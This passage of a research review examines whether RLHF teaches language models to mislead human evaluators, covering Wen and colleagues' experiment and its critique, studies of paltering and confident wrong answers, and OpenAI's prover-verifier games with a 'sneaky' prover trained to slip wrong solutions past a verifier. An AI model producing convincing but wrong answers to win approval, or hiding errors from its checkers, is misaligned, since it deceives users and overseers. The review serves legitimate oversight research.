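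The language model did not see the full story either, because the code cut each prompt to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), while the stories averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still settled the answer, and it classified about 87% of them as insufficient. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Since such a model gives almost the same answer every time, training can change only how it argues.

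The researchers then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's instructions so it could distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed around 50%.

Because the critics changed several things at once, it is harder to tell which changes mattered. In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but again withheld most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the model or the instructions.

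Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They said they had made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software often shortens long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones.

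The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since many raters skip the source, as Anthropic's crowdworkers often did with web links. But the readers in this experiment could read the story, so the reward model was a worse judge than the people it was supposed to imitate. Judges in the earlier debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cite didn't have the whole story, but they could see which quotations were genuine. The reply also gives no reason, apart from cost, for hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer. The paper mentioned neither restriction, so its readers couldn't tell how far the setup was from good practice.

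#### What the evidence on each side establishes

The critique doesn't undermine the finding that the 35 readers accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the originals, though nobody had instructed the trained models to mislead them. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward can't measure whether an answer is correct, but it doesn't show that this happens when a developer gives both models the information they need.

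The rerun by Chandna and colleagues shows that a model given the full story can earn a higher reward by being right more often. They tested only the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether the model's remaining mistakes became harder to catch. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, as in the table of invented figures above.

Even then, readers might accept fewer wrong answers than before training. If they accepted 70.2% of the repaired model's wrong answers, the same rate as for the original trained model, and the repaired model was 72% accurate, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. Before training, the model was 49% accurate and readers accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers, which comes to about 24 per 100 questions.

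Training on true correctness improved the reading model's accuracy, which counts slightly against the critique, because that improvement would be surprising if most of the stories lacked the information needed. Perhaps the excerpts held useful clues without settling the answer unambiguously, which was GPT-4o's test. Or perhaps one of the two answers was often more plausible even without the story.

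The programming result is better supported. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off the problem description about a third of the time and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. They did not retrain this model, but they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the effect. The result's main weakness is that it depends on ten students and on a reward that checked only two easy tests. More tests would make it harder for the model to pass with a wrong program.

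### Higher ratings and misleading language

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF can increase both approval and misleading language. The training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). This comparison doesn't measure how often a careful person would have noticed the misleading language.

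*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models that developers had refined, in part with human feedback, were much more likely to give a sensible-looking wrong answer, and people checking the answers often missed mistakes on hard questions. Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is not the solution. But the models differed in size as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. A model that answers more questions will also make more mistakes on hard ones, even if each mistake is no more persuasive than before.

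Developers may not notice the problem when they test the reward model, because the usual test can miss bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that asking people to confirm their ratings is a weak check, though missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was poor.

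Wu then corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of them was enough to halve the reward signal, but it barely changed the standard measure, which is how often the reward model picks the preferred answer from a pair. A developer who looked only at that measure would think the ratings were fine.

Reading a sample of outputs may not help much either, since Wen and colleagues point out that the same arguments can fool developers too. A safer check is to have judges assess new outputs from the trained model on questions whose answers the developer already knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes something similar for tasks with no clear answer key, where experts supply the correct verdicts and non-experts test different methods of oversight. It warns that AI-written safety research could pass extensive human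 checks and still be badly wrong.

### Training only for correct answers

If rewarding a model for people's approval is risky, a developer could reward it only for correct answers. The model would then have no incentive to persuade a judge, but also none to write clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested the effect on legibility, meaning how easily a judge can check a solution and notice its errors, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

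OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which 75 contractors judged whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator, scratch paper or internet. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments in total. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. As the model's training went on, contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

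Part of the decline may reflect length, because a solution that takes a minute to read can't be checked in 45 seconds. The instructions told contractors they might not have time to read everything. The gap might have been smaller without a time limit. The published results also combine two kinds of error, so they don't show whether contractors accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones. Wen and colleagues' readers mostly made the first kind of error after the model was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward.

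Later studies also found that the reasoning that leads to the best answers isn't necessarily the easiest to follow, though they measured people's opinions and not their ability to find mistakes. In *R2IF* (2026), eight evaluators each assessed five tasks in which a model chose software functions to call. Training with a simple right-or-wrong reward lowered the average comprehensibility rating from 3.15 to 2.73, while a reward that also covered the reasoning raised it to 4.83. The study reports that the increase is statistically significant but gives no such result for the drop, and eight evaluators are too few to establish whether the drop is real. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek-R1's own traces more demanding and frustrating than summaries of those traces or reasoning generated by a reliable algorithm.

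A model's reasoning can stay readable through training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which research ideas would succeed. One model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the reward for using the right format. Two others, which had first learned from written examples of reasoning, remained coherent under the same kind of training.

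### A game with helpful and sneaky roles

Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility by training the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier that predicted whether a solution was correct. The verifier's initial training used roughly a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. They hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

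Each round had two phases. The researchers first trained the verifier on pairs of right and wrong solutions, much like an ordinary reward model, but with labels from known answers instead of people's preferences. They then trained the prover, instructing it to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier, provided they were right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one.

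For each solution, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score for that problem and role to get V′. The reward was

- V′, if V′ was above 0 and the solution suited the role
- −V′, if V′ was above 0 but the solution did not suit the role
- −1, if V′ was 0 or below

For example, a solution that scores 0.8 above average gets 0.8 in the helpful role if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. The sneaky role reverses these rewards. Any unconvincing solution gets −1, whether right or wrong. An alternative that put correctness first worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles under this alternative, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

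After each round, the researchers added the new sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so old tricks stopped working and the prover had to find new ones. OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly made Shawna 9 but multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The later solution's arithmetic is all correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the question.

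Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the 75 contractors checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the contractors checked its solutions as well as they had checked the starting model's.

The game made solutions more legible but, according to OpenAI, improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts final accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with correctness-only training. Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier was ten times smaller still, while a verifier as large as the prover led to good problem-solving but solutions that were hard to read.

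#### The flawed pilot

Kirchner and colleagues also state in their abstract that people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as training progressed. This result comes only from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the training rounds in order over about a month. The researchers acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could have caused the whole decline, and learning could have hidden part of a larger one.

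The main study randomised which solutions people saw, but it included none from the sneaky role. Its wrong solutions from the game were mistakes the prover made while trying to be right. The study is therefore good evidence that the game made honest mistakes easier to judge, at least under time pressure. It is still unclear whether people can avoid being fooled by a model trained to deceive the verifier, and the pilot gives some reason for concern.

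The pilot also included a version in which the prover wasn't assigned a role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. The verifier became harder to fool, but contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly between rounds. Because of the pilot's flaws, this is only weak evidence that the training doesn't help people, but it shows that improving an automatic judge doesn't necessarily make solutions easier for people to check.

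### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn the first model's work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026, training a solver only to get correct answers and then training a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer while convincing a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

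| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the new method's advantage. The solver had already worked through each problem before the translator began, while the model in the ordinary game had to find the answer and write the checkable proof at the same time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that letting that model reason first might have narrowed the gap. They also used Llama 2, so the benefit may be much larger or smaller for stronger models.

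They did not test the translations on people, and report only that the text became shorter and better structured. Such a test would need to focus on the solver's mistakes. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and in those cases a translator that keeps the solver's answers will write a tidy solution ending in a wrong answer. People could catch more of these mistakes because the tidier text exposes the faulty step, or fewer because it hides the hesitations that made them suspicious.

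Kim and Lee use "faithful" to mean only that the two answers match. A translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a completely different argument and still get the full score for faithfulness.

An automatic reader may not show which errors people would catch. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores a reasoning trace by its length, its repetition and whether a weaker language model can successfully continue from part of it. The weaker model may successfully continue a trace that contains an error a person would catch, or fail because of wording a person would find clear. Kirchner and colleagues did find that legibility to a small model carried over to people, which surprised them, but they showed this only for school mathematics.
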